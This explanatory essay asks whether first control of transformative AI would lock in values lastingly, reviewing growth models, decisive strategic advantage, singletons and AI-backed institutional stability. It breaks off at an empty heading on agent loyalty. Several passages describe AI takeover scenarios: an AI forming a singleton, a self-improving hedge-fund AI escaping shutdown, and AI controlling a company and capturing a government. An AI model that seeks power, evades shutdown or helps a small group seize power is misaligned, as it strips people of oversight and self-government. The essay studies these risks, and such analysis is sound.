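# Whether first control of transformative AI would give a lasting or a temporary say over values

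## What is being asked, and the terms needed to ask it

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Some philosophers and AI researchers hold that whoever controls it first could settle which values govern the world for a very long time, perhaps for as long as civilisation lasts. Others expect rivals, cultural change or the winner's own second thoughts to undo whatever was settled. The answer matters because people might take risks for a permanent say over the future that they would not take for a ten-year lead.

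Suppose a company builds the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as a human. The company writes down the values it wants the system to have, trains the system to hold them, and puts copies to work in laboratories, ministries and armies. Companies already write down values for their AI systems. Anthropic, a US developer, has a constitution for its Claude models, whose central aim is for Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent". *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article from the California Law Review, quotes an instruction that Claude refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even at Anthropic's request. The philosopher William MacAskill, interviewed by Robert Wiblin in February 2026, expects people to hand more and more decisions to AI systems, and points out that a handful of companies currently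 decide how those systems use their discretion.

The first to control transformative AI could also be a state rather than a company. In GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan*, Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, argues that the United States should build a technological lead over China and use it to prioritize safety. His plan requires the lead to last about as long as the safety work takes, while the claim that the winner's values will govern the far future requires much more than a lead of that length.

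How much the company's constitution must survive depends on how long it has to last. After ten years, the people who wrote it are probably still alive and in their jobs, and the obvious threat is a competitor with an equally good system. After 1,000 years, dozens of human generations have passed, unless medicine has abolished ageing, and the AI systems enforcing the constitution have met many situations that its drafters never imagined. A million years is longer than our species has existed, and is enough time for even very rare kinds of failure to happen.

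The direct route from the company's head start to any of those dates has four links:

1. The lead becomes dominance, so that no rival can contest the company's power.
2. The company, or whoever it hands over to, stays in power.
3. The holder's values stay the same.
4. Those values still shape outcomes, so that the world looks different from how it would have looked had someone else won.

That last condition is needed because a ruler may sincerely hold a set of values but be unable to act on them if every important choice has to serve survival against competitors. Every possible winner might also have ended up with the same values, in which case those values would persist but it would have made no difference who won.

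### Regimes and their values can part company

Staying in power is different from keeping the same values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe The Future*, the economist Robin Hanson observes that firms, clubs, cities and nations are roughly immortal, yet their values often change greatly. An organisation outlives its members by recruiting new ones and adapting to new conditions, and both can bring in new values.

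*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that a regime can hardly ensure that its human supporters never waver, but could much more easily ensure the permanent loyalty of AI supporters, which would help regimes "(or their values)" to persist. The claim about values is separate from the claim about regimes. AI supporters loyal to a person would keep him in office and carry out whatever he later came to want. Only AI supporters loyal to a text, or to the person's original wishes, would keep the values fixed, and they might have to oppose the ruler himself to do so.

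Values can also survive the regime that spread them. The EA Forum's *short summary of what we owe the future* recounts how Confucianism began as a rather obscure school of thought and then stayed influential for over a thousand years as Chinese dynasties rose and fell. *Position* (2026), a paper on which values AI developers should aim for, cites research that traces present differences in values to events whose institutional causes vanished long ago. So the fall of the first controller would not by itself show that its say was temporary. But these cases are evidence that values can stay influential, not that they stay unchanged. A doctrine that lasts because each generation reinterprets it gives its founders weaker control than someone writing an AI constitution presumably wants.

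### Terms for power

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* defined a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination, according to a participant in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on the book. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the advantage is relative to its time, so a technology that would have been enough in the year 1000 might not be enough now. It also notes that domination may require much more than the ability to destroy, because the dominant party may have to be safe from existing and future attacks. A state can have the advantage even if nobody within it does. Grace replied to the suggestion that the United States could have dominated the world with its first atomic bombs by saying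 that a small group inside the country would have found it hard to do the same.

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. According to Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005), its powers include preventing any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and exerting effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a sufficiently powerful friendly machine, or even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces on everyone else. A world government on Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach.

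The concepts of a decisive strategic advantage and a singleton overlap less than people tend to assume. A country might hold a decisive strategic advantage and decline to use it, and a singleton might form by treaty without anyone having had such an advantage. Both concepts concern power. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form, and allows that one "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance and similar technologies let it suppress internal challengers. But a democratic singleton could be stable in his sense and still vote out its founders' values within a generation.

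### Terms for permanence

Writers use "lock-in" for the step from having power to having a lasting effect, but they define it differently. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, means that key facts about society, such as who rules or which ideologies dominate, stay in place indefinitely, plausibly for billions of years. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, writes of humanity "getting locked into a bad set of futures", including extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. For him, lock-in occurs when key aspects of civilisation's future have become almost impossible to change.

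Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, reject that test and define lock-in by a fall in uncertainty. They count a feature of the long-term future as locked in at a given time if it was notably uncertain beforehand how the feature would turn out, and afterwards a much smaller set of possibilities has a non-trivial probability. Global value lock-in is the special case in which powerful actors might have adopted many different values before some date, but afterwards all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt others.

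The company's constitution shows why the wording matters. Suppose the enforcing AI is physically able to amend the text tomorrow but, because of its training, never will. Whether change is "almost impossible" then depends on whether the AI counts as an agent with an option to amend. Finnveden and colleagues think such judgements are often difficult for entities built to dislike certain changes. Defining lock-in by how predictable the constitution's future is avoids this difficulty, but it also includes some unexpected cases. If many independent groups sent out colonists in different directions and made global coordination permanently infeasible, that would be a lock-in event, although nobody would be in charge. They also acknowledge that the definition does not separate a rash decision to freeze someone's current opinions from the settled view of a society that has reflected at length and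 remains open to argument. This limitation is tolerable when asking whether a first controller's say would last, but not when asking whether it would be good.

MacAskill thinks this is the best available definition of lock-in, but he still prefers another term. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he objects that "lock-in" suggests a state nobody can escape, when in one of the central cases a group in power could change its mind but won't. Defining lock-in as a state that persists is also a problem, because a society might be stuck in a cycle of booms and busts and never stay in one state for long. There is also no clear point at which uncertainty becomes "notable" or its reduction "significant". He instead uses "persistent path-dependence" for an effect that could easily have failed to occur, lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's life, and predictably changes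 the expected value of the future. Persistent path-dependence comes in degrees. MacAskill's rough estimate is that the variance in the value of the future will shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI.

MacAskill gives the example of a superintelligence that makes either the United States or China the global hegemon. In either case, the hegemon's system of government might change dramatically over the following centuries, and the long-run future might still differ depending on which country had won. The first controller's say would then have been temporary on a strict reading of "lock-in" but lasting on MacAskill's, although the winner might get nothing it would recognise as its own programme.

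### How small the yearly risk has to be

The hazard rate of an arrangement is the chance per year that it ends, given that it has lasted so far. If the rate is a constant *h*, the chance of surviving *t* years is (1 − *h*)^*t*. The half-life is the time an arrangement has an even chance of surviving, and is roughly 0.69 divided by *h*. A rate of 1% a year gives a half-life of about 69 years. An even chance of lasting a million years requires a rate of about 0.00007% a year, which is about 14,000 times lower.

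| Hazard per year | Half-life | Chance of lasting 10 years | 1,000 years | 1,000,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 years | 90% | 0.004% | effectively zero |
| 0.1% | 693 years | 99% | 37% | effectively zero |
| 0.01% | about 6,900 years | 99.9% | 90% | effectively zero |
| 0.00007% | about 1,000,000 years | over 99.99% | 99.9% | about 50% |

If the company has a 1% chance each year of losing power, a 1% chance of its values changing, and a 1% chance of outside pressures stopping those values from having an effect, and these risks are independent, the direct route fails at about 3% a year and has a half-life of 23 years. Nearly eliminating one of these risks helps little if another remains high. The chance that the lead becomes dominance applies only once, at the start. If it is one in three, the probability that the direct route still holds at any later date is a third of what it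 would be if dominance were certain.

All this assumes a constant rate, but the case for very long persistence mostly depends on the rate falling over time. MacAskill imagines the leaders of a world government who will very probably stay in power for 10 years, use that time to make a further 20 years very likely, use the 20 to secure another 40, and so on. He calls this lock-in escape velocity. If "very likely" means 90% for each stage, a figure chosen only for illustration, the government starts with a hazard of about 1% a year but has about a 17% chance of surviving the 17 stages needed to pass a million years. If the hazard stayed at its starting level, that chance would be practically nil. The argument therefore depends on whether each period of security can be used to secure a longer one. Rulers have long had a motive to do this, and the new claim is that AI would give them the means.

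Uncertainty about the rate has a similar effect. Someone who is 90% confident that the hazard is 1% a year, and gives the remaining 10% to a hazard of 0.00007%, should put the chance of lasting a million years at about 5%, all of it from the less likely case. This limits what history can settle, because past institutions are evidence about past rates. MacAskill compares civilisation to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves wildly and unpredictably during the spin but always comes to rest. The comparison shows that past change is compatible with later stability, but it gives no reason to think that change is slowing. For that, he relies on what technology would do to particular causes of change, such as death, rebellion and invasion.

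Small yearly chances can also add up to lock-in, as Finnveden and colleagues point out. A society with some fixed chance each year of entering a state that it will not leave should be expected to enter one over a long enough period. Karnofsky adds that societies opposed to lock-in keep getting new chances to change their minds, while a few years under a society that favours it could be enough to bring it about. This is a decent argument that something gets locked in eventually, but it doesn't support the idea that the locked-in values would be those of whoever controlled AGI first.

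### Four expectations

Opinions differ on which link will hold. One position is that the winner fixes the outcome. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make this technologically feasible, but don't claim it is likely. A second is that rivals erode the winner's settlement. Karnofsky, who is undecided, names competition between societies as the source of change that technology seems least likely to remove. A third is that the winner might change its own values. Even a world dictator might cede power or reflect at length, though MacAskill doubts that someone who never has to face an opposing argument would reflect much. The fourth is that selection, the spread of some values because their holders grow, survive or persuade better, determines the outcome whoever wins. Hanson treats selection as a different process from takeover and complains that MacAskill's book mixes up the two.

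## Models of how an early lead could become dominance

A company or state that reaches AGI first might be only months ahead of its nearest rival. For this to lead directly to a lasting say over values, the lead must first become dominance. Most of the proposed mechanisms rely on AI speeding up further progress, but they differ on who would benefit. Bostrom's argument is mainly about a single project that leaps ahead, while more recent models are about countries or alliances whose economies pull further ahead of everyone else's.

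### From a fast takeoff to a singleton

Bostrom uses "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. According to Grace's summary of a chapter of *Superintelligence*, a project gets a decisive strategic advantage if it is far enough ahead of the others in capability, and a faster takeoff widens the gap. Suppose a second project follows the same path six months behind the first. If the takeoff lasts ten years, the two projects' takeoffs overlap for nine and a half years, and the leader may never be much more capable than its rival. If it lasts a week, the leader finishes months before its rival begins.

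One project might become dominant even if its takeoff overlaps with a rival's. If progress accelerates, a rival that starts slightly late may still be far less capable when the leader reaches superintelligence. Bostrom also thinks the size of the gap depends on how easily ideas spread, whether a government regulates or seizes the winner's gains, and whether being far ahead makes it easier to stay ahead.

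A decisive strategic advantage leads to dominance only if its holder uses it. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be more likely than a human group to use such an advantage to form a singleton, partly because human groups are averse to risk. A participant in Grace's reading group imagined offering the United States a 50% chance of global hegemony and a 50% chance of destruction. The country would probably have refused, but an AI without risk aversion or moral constraints might accept. If so, an AI pursuing its own goals is the actor best placed to form a singleton, and the people who built it may have no say over its values.

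Bostrom also has broader reasons than this argument for thinking that a singleton will more likely than not form eventually. His 2005 paper points to a long trend towards larger social organisation, from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies. He thinks that better surveillance, reliable lie detection and AI could make a singleton easier to create, although cryptography might make some kinds harder. People might also want one to prevent arms races or a wasteful rush to colonise space, especially after a catastrophe, just as the League of Nations and the United Nations were founded after world wars. Finally, an agency with a decisive technological lead could use it to stop others from catching up.

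Only the last of these reasons particularly favours whoever is first to transformative AI. If states negotiated a singleton after a catastrophe, it would presumably reflect a bargain between them. So someone could accept Bostrom's conclusion about singletons and still doubt that the first controller of AGI would run one.

### Hanson and Christiano against a sudden local takeoff

In *I Still Don't Get Foom*, a post criticising Bostrom's book, Hanson rejects the idea that one project would suddenly get far ahead of the rest of the world. ("Foom" is slang for an AI rapidly improving itself.) He thinks being good at many things mostly requires many separate tools and pieces of knowledge, which people and firms across the economy discover and trade with each other. A small team might find a better way to build AI, but it would still need most of what everyone else knows. If Hanson is right, AI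 could transform the economy quickly without any one project being responsible for much of the change.

A participant in the reading group who cited Hanson's post imagined a hedge fund that secretly builds a self-improving AI. The AI becomes superhuman at hacking, reading business documents and trading. Competitors notice the fund's profits and investigators start looking for insider trading, but the AI hasn't yet learned how to influence politicians or avoid being switched off. How quickly an AI with superhuman skill at AI research could acquire these missing skills depends on whether it can work them out inside a data centre or has to learn them through slow dealings with the world.

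In a guest contribution to the same discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that a small group with better technology will still do further research more slowly than the rest of the world unless its advantage outweighs its smaller size. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he called conceivable but unlikely. Small groups also tend to sell or lease their technology, because it is worth more when more people use it.

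Christiano allowed for an exception. If the importance of different resources changed abruptly, for example because AI research capacity suddenly mattered most, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources by today's valuation might end up with 90%. But he pointed out that this scenario relies on people not seeing the change coming, and he thought clearer communication and decision-making could make it much less likely. Bostrom and his critics therefore disagree more about whether one project could make a huge, sudden jump while everyone else was unprepared than about whether such a jump would give its owner dominance.

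### What a one-year lead is worth when growth accelerates

A lead can grow without any sudden jump. For example, suppose two actors' output follows the same accelerating curve, one year apart. Each actor's output is inversely proportional to the time it has left before a "singularity", the date at which the formula would give infinite output. Real output cannot become infinite, so the formula must fail before then.

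| Time the leader has left | Leader's output (10 years left = 1) | Time until it next doubles | Leader's output divided by follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1 | 5 years | 1.1 |
| 1 year | 10 | 6 months | 2 |
| 1 month | 120 | about 2 weeks | 13 |
| 4 days | about 910 | 2 days | about 92 |

The ratio in the last column is how much the leader's economy has grown over the past year, because the follower is now where the leader was a year ago. Under ordinary exponential growth the ratio is constant, so a country growing at 3% a year with a one-year lead stays 3% ahead indefinitely. Under the accelerating curve the ratio reaches 100 a few hours after the last row. By then the leader's economy is roughly a thousand times as large as it was when it had ten years left.

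The argument needs room for about a thousandfold growth before energy, materials or something else limits it. A limit on the speed of growth would be less of a problem. If output could never double faster than once a month, a one-year lead would eventually amount to twelve doublings, or a ratio of about 4,000, as long as both economies could keep growing. But if the leader's economy reaches a maximum size, the follower's reaches the same size a year later. If the leader stopped growing when it was 100 times larger than the follower, it would still be about 50 times larger after six months but only about nine times larger after eleven, so it would have less than a year to do something permanent with its advantage.

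### Could a country outgrow everyone else?

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson uses the same kind of curve to ask whether a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone. He calls growth superexponential if the growth rate keeps rising. Today, a country cannot quickly turn extra output into extra workers. Once AI and robots can do all cognitive and physical work, it could spend its output on more labour, which would produce more output to spend on still more labour. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth this much.

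In his model, output at time *t* is *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is starting output and *k* sets the speed. A larger economy reaches its singularity sooner, so its size works like a lead in time. An economy that is 10% larger than its rival and ten years from its singularity is effectively one year ahead (the first row of the table). If countries didn't trade or copy each other, the largest would end up with almost all of world output.

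Because countries can trade with each other, a country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. The United States has about 25%, so if it cut itself off, the other 75% could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States and its allies together are already above half, and Davidson thinks AI could take the United States past half on its own. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he reckons a similar gain would give the United States about 70%. China might pass half instead if developing superintelligence requires a huge industrial build-out.

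No country can make everything it needs, so cutting off trade would force the leader to recreate foreign industries, including the work of ASML, the Dutch company whose machines make advanced chips. But if ending trade cut everyone's output to a third, a leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half. It could therefore threaten to stop trading and bargain for terms that preserved its faster growth, or it could separate gradually. If output were doubling every year or faster, the leader would soon recover what it had lost.

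Davidson sees the spread of technology as a bigger obstacle to dominance. Followers can copy what the leader had to discover, which is how Japan and later China grew faster than the United States in the twentieth century. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. Customers can train their own models on the output of an AI they rent, and take apart any robot they buy. Davidson also expects the most valuable uses of AI to need factories and workers that are mostly outside the leading country. American AI might teach workers in German factories to build better robots, so the robots would be in Germany from the start. Competing American companies would want those deals, and to protect the lead the government would have to block them, making the country poorer in the short run.

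He therefore concludes that the leader probably could outgrow the world, but only with "a concerted and well-coordinated effort" to keep its technology from spreading. He doubts that the United States would make this effort alone, particularly against other democracies. He thinks the most likely version is that the United States and its allies extend their export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. The "winner" would then be a coalition whose members still had to agree on what to do with their dominance.

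Such a coalition might also worry about setting a precedent. If 51 out of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology or AI-enabled commitments might hold the group together. A single country has less to worry about because its government can stop part of the economy from breaking away.

Claiming resources in space could make a temporary lead last. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever controls the solar system would have vastly more energy than anyone confined to this planet. A country with 60% of world output might only be able to claim 60% of the new resources, unless being first gave it a special advantage. But a country that already had 90%, and would otherwise lose its lead when its technology stopped improving, could lock in that share by claiming 90% of the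 solar system. If a follower matched the leader's technology a year later, the leader may already own most of the resources available for further growth.

Davidson thinks a single company outgrowing the world is less likely, though "strikingly plausible". The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, and would then have to use its advantage in thinking to build factories and robots before the monopoly ended. In his example, the company acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months to overtake the roughly $400 trillion owned by everyone else. If its capital doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion. He expected capital to double only about once a year soon after AGI, so he would bet against the company. He later said that more advanced AI made the scenario more plausible. The government would have strong reasons to intervene well before the company got that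 far.

### Leaks at human speed

Kokotajlo, a forecaster who studies AI, thinks the spread of technology might help followers less than it has in the past. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), he assumed that AI would produce something like the industrial revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that at several points in the last 300 years, a 30-year technological lead would have been enough to take over the world. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. At 10 to 100 times the speed, the equivalent lead would be 0.3 to 3 years.

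He then claimed that leaks and spying wouldn't speed up to match, because they would still depend on humans, human institutions and much the same internet. Suppose engineers take a year to obtain a foreign robot, work out how it was made and start producing copies. At today's pace the copy would be a year out of date, but if the leader were making a century's worth of progress each year, it would be a century out of date. Kokotajlo also expected leading projects to be able to live on money from investors or governments for five years or so, so they wouldn't have to sell their best technology. Even in this gradual scenario, he put the chance that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more.

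The reply works best if the copiers have no comparable AI. If German or Chinese engineers have AI that is only somewhat worse than the leader's, they can use it to speed up copying as well as invention, and they have the finished product to work from. They might be renting that AI from the leader's own companies. How fast technology spreads would then depend on how good an AI the leader lets others use, and whether the leader can stop them from using it to copy its work.

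Kokotajlo later wrote in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that his argument had a different flaw, because he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If every project keeps its discoveries secret, the leader's advantage in ideas grows while its lead in time stays the same. He compares this to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart and stay three seconds apart as the distance between them grows. If the leader gets only 10% of its new ideas from its own research and 90% from discoveries available to everyone, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars equally. The distance between them still grows slightly, but the gap in seconds becomes much smaller.

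The illustration assumed that the follower would stay one year behind, which won't hold if most progress is public. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through a gradual takeoff could be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century. He still thought that a company doing around 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start could probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. The disagreement is now largely about what share of progress the leader produces and can keep private, which is easier to investigate than the speed of a hypothetical takeoff.

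### When the gap feeds itself

Davidson's argument relies on one curve and a series of adjustments. Sytsma (2026), at the American research organisation RAND, modelled several kinds of feedback together in *Decisive Economic Advantage*. He defines a decisive economic advantage as occurring when economic feedback keeps widening the gap between a leader and a follower until the follower has no feasible way to restore the balance in time to matter.

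Sytsma's model tracks the gaps between two economic blocs in AI quality, AI deployment and the hardware to run AI. Some versions also track a gap in other capital. Better AI encourages wider deployment, which provides experience that improves the AI and extra income that pays for more hardware. Sytsma assumes that AGI can fully replace human labour, that both blocs can deploy it reliably, and that nobody loses control of it.

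With plenty of hardware, the core of the model is two equations. If *x* is the gap in AI quality and *z* is the gap in deployment, both measured on a logarithmic scale, then once the initial head start has faded

- rate of change of *x* = *ax* + *bz*
- rate of change of *z* = *cx* + *dz*

Sytsma uses Greek letters for the coefficients written here as *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. The coefficients *a* and *d* describe how each gap changes on its own. A negative *a* means that ideas spread and the quality gap tends to close, while a positive *a* means that better AI helps its owner pull further ahead. The coefficient *b* is how much deployment improves the AI, and *c* is how much better AI increases deployment. The blocs converge only if *a* + *d* is negative and *ad* is greater than *bc*.

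Convergence can fail in three ways. If *a* is positive, the quality gap widens on its own, which Sytsma calls an intelligence explosion. With *a* at 0.1 and no other effects, a twofold advantage would grow to fourfold in about seven years and sixteenfold in fourteen. Even if *a* and *d* are both negative, the loop between quality and deployment can be strong enough to outweigh them. In one of his examples, each gap would halve in about three and a half years if left alone, but the loop still widens the gaps. Finally, if hardware is scarce, the leader can reinvest its extra income in more of it, and the shortage that had slowed the leader then holds back the follower.

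Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of a 20-year period, with head starts of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and capital adjusting quickly or slowly. The blocs converged in only 20 to 24% of runs, depending on the scenario. In 39 to 62% of runs, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. Longer head starts made this outcome more common but hardly affected how often the blocs converged. In the remaining runs the blocs technically diverged, but the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

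These percentages depend on the wide ranges from which Sytsma evenly drew the unknown parameters, so they aren't probabilities of dominance. The range for *a* went from −0.3 to 0.5, which meant that about 62% of draws assumed an intelligence explosion, in which the quality gap reinforces itself. Nearly four in five of those runs reached a hundredfold difference in income, compared with about one in twenty of the others. Someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is unlikely would therefore find little reason in the model to expect extreme dominance within 20 years.

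The upper limit for *a* rests on a series of guesses. Sytsma took an estimate of how much automating AI research would speed up software progress, assumed that half of that progress would matter for AI quality in his sense, and assumed that a quarter of the speed-up would remain as a lasting gap after the follower had copied what it could. He also held the parameters constant throughout each run. He notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, the gap would settle at some very large size instead of growing without limit. The model is therefore more useful for identifying the important parameters than for estimating their values.

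Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times richer. The most forceful package restricted the leader's access to advanced chips, supply chains and infrastructure. It prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but only 12% of the cases with one. Acting earlier raised the second figure to about 25%. A follower that waits until the leader's advantage is obvious may therefore act too late, at least in an intelligence explosion, the scenario that produces nearly all the cases of dominance.

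### Nuclear weapons and preventive action

These results all concern output and income. Davidson deliberately leaves out the possibility that other countries would intervene by force, and Sytsma says that whether economic dominance becomes military or political dominance depends partly on deterrence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicts in "The Free World Must Prevail", a section of *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence will give "a decisive economic and military advantage".

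Nuclear weapons make the step from economic to military dominance harder than Kokotajlo's examples suggest. A wooden warship could do little damage to an ironclad, but an old nuclear missile can still destroy a modern city if it gets through. If a follower has 1,000 warheads and the leader can stop 99% of them, ten still arrive. Being 100 times richer doesn't solve this by itself. The leader would need to find the follower's submarines and mobile launchers, disable its command systems, or build defences that almost never fail, and be confident that this would work the first time. Superintelligent AI might provide these capabilities, but that is a claim about military technology that doesn't follow from the growth models.

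A follower might also act before the leader is ready. One participant in Grace's reading group mentioned Operation Opera, Israel's 1981 air strike on an Iraqi nuclear reactor. Equivalent attacks on an AI project would include sabotage, cyberattacks, blockades and strikes on data centres. If the leader simply traded less and grew faster, as in Davidson's route, rivals would have a weaker excuse for war but just as much to lose.

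Such an attack would be hard to time. In the illustration above, the leader is only twice as strong with a year to go, and nearly all the growth in its advantage comes after that. The follower has to act while the gap still looks manageable, based on a forecast that may be wrong. A threat to start a nuclear war because another country's economy is about to accelerate would be hard to believe. Covert sabotage is more credible, though it may only delay the leader. The chance of a bargain instead depends on what each side expects to lose.

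Deterrence could also succeed without preserving a balance of power. A nuclear-armed follower might keep its territory and government while the leader took nearly all the resources of the solar system. The leader wouldn't have a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense, because it couldn't dominate the follower's territory. But the leader's values could still shape almost everything elsewhere.

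### Taking over a leading state from inside

Nuclear weapons deter foreign governments but do little to stop a group that already has access to its own government. In his review, Kokotajlo says that when he talks about a company taking over the world, he imagines it taking over the US government through "tech-enhanced lobbying, activism, and maybe some skullduggery", rather than fighting a war against the United States. In his scenario, AI systems might already control the company by then.

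Taking over an existing state gets around Christiano's objection about scale. A billion-dollar team would need an enormous increase in productivity to outproduce the world, but it might need much less to take over a state that already has a quarter of the world's output. The Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires came up in the reading group as an example of a few hundred people defeating millions. One participant objected that disease and hostage-taking had helped the Spanish, and another that large numbers of local rebels had joined them. Kokotajlo replied that an AI would have human allies too. It might advise one side in a conflict between human factions and end up in charge afterwards.

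Coups have usually needed the cooperation of many people, any of whom could refuse. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to keep the government running, and enough of the population has to go to work. If AI systems do most of those jobs, the group that controls the systems no longer needs that cooperation. That group might be a company's leadership, a head of state or a few officials with the right access. It would still have to get control before others noticed, and the armed forces would have to rely on AI enough for human refusals not to matter.

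A coup would also remove the obstacle to dominance that troubles Davidson most. He doubts that the United States would keep its technology from spreading, because its companies compete to sell abroad and many of its citizens would object to excluding other democracies. A small group that seized power might care less about foreign sales or public objections. Davidson argues that such a group, with obedient AI running the government and much of the economy, could block the trades that help other countries catch up. Neither he nor Kokotajlo estimates how likely this is. If it happened, the values with a chance of lasting would be those of the few people who had taken over, which might have little in common with those of the country that had won the AI race.

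## The argument that AI could hold an institution's values fixed

Even if the company with the constitution, or a small group that has taken over a state, gains uncontested power, the constitution still has to outlast the people who wrote it. *AGI and Lock-in* gives the fullest argument that AI would make this possible. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman imagine that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up an institution, give it some set of values and let it defend itself. They argue that with AGI, the institution could pursue those values for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions.

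Their claim is only about feasibility, and they allow that almost nobody might want to build an institution whose goals they couldn't later change. They also assume dominance and give no reason to think the first developer of AGI would achieve it. Their argument requires only AGI, not superintelligence, although developers might need extra time after building the first AGI to make it stable enough.

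A dominant institution could lose its values because the record of them decays, because the agents carrying them out stop being loyal, or because someone overthrows it. Finnveden and colleagues call their arguments about records and overthrow solid, but they are less sure about loyalty. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but say they can't identify and rule out every possible source of drift.

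They are especially confident that a civilisation could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by giving up economic growth and new technology. To last for billions or trillions of years, it would have to leave Earth before the sun makes it uninhabitable, and it might meet aliens. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years, and they consider a probability of at least 20% fairly robust. These are probabilities that such a society is possible, so the probability that one will exist must be lower.

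### A record that can answer questions

A written constitution records only some of what its drafters meant. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of the Bible, which contains too little for anyone to work out what its authors would have thought about dilemmas that new technology has created. A stored mind could hold much more of this information. One option is whole-brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular person's brain. Another is an AI that discusses the constitution at length with its drafters, works through unusual cases with them and keeps enough data about them to predict their views.

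In his Forethought essay on path-dependence, MacAskill imagines a hegemon that trains an AGI to understand a constitution and to have the goal of enforcing it. Every military and police robot obeys the constitution and defers to that AGI in disputes. The hegemon stores copies of the AGI's neural weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) in several places, and reloads the original to check on later versions. MacAskill compares this to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

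An emulated founder might change his mind after learning what has happened since his death. An AI trained on the constitution might be steadier, but once the drafters are dead nobody can check its predictions about them. The institution would then be preserving the AI's reading of the constitution on the day someone stored the AI. The founders might accept that. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that people could prefer one imperfect handover to an AI over a long series of imperfect handovers between human generations.

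### What copies protect against

In the online discussion of *AGI and Lock-in*, a commenter asked how much extra storage it would take to keep a petabyte (a million gigabytes) free of errors for a billion years. Finnveden used a failure rate for ordinary computer memory of about 1.5 in 100 billion per bit per day. At that rate, a single bit has about a 0.4% chance of lasting a billion years unchanged. If the computer holds three copies of each bit and resets them every day to the majority value, the petabyte picks up about a million errors over that time. With five copies of each bit, the whole petabyte has about a 99.99% chance of surviving intact.

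Finnveden added complete backups at five sites to guard against earthquakes and careless staff. If each site has a 0.1% chance of losing its copy each day, and someone replaces any lost copy within a day, there is about a 99.96% chance that at least one copy always survives. This scheme needs 25 petabytes of storage for one petabyte of data. The commenter wondered if this would put a civilisation at a disadvantage against less careful rivals. Finnveden replied that it would take few resources if it covered only a few crucial files, such as the minds of a few decision-makers.

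The five-site figure assumes that accidents happen independently. If there were also a one-in-a-trillion chance each day that something destroyed all five sites at once, the chance of surviving a billion years would drop to about 69%. Finnveden and colleagues accept that a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could defeat the scheme, but they make a very strong case that it would withstand ordinary hardware faults.

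They propose a similar method for judgements. Several AI systems with slightly different backgrounds would each consider a question, and the institution would follow the majority. Suppose each system gives the wrong answer 1% of the time. Three systems produce a wrong majority if at least two of them err, which happens about 0.03% of the time when their errors are independent. The last column of the table adds a 0.5% chance of something that misleads every system at once.

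| Systems voting | Wrong majority if errors are independent | Wrong majority with the shared cause added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.53% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.501% |

Five systems are about a thousand times more reliable than one if there is no shared cause. The shared cause reduces that advantage to only a factor of three, and adding more systems then makes almost no difference.

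Shared causes of error are a much bigger problem for judgement than for storage. Cosmic rays have no tendency to flip the same bit in two data centres, but copies of an AI share the same training and any blind spots it left. Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, imagined a civilisation that has locked in the goal of maximising pleasure. One of its AI systems finds an apparently convincing argument for arranging matter in a new way that would produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument exploits a flaw in reasoning that most of the civilisation's AI systems share, and the new arrangement actually maximises something else. A vote among the systems wouldn't help, because nearly all of them would find the argument convincing.

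### Keeping the agents loyal

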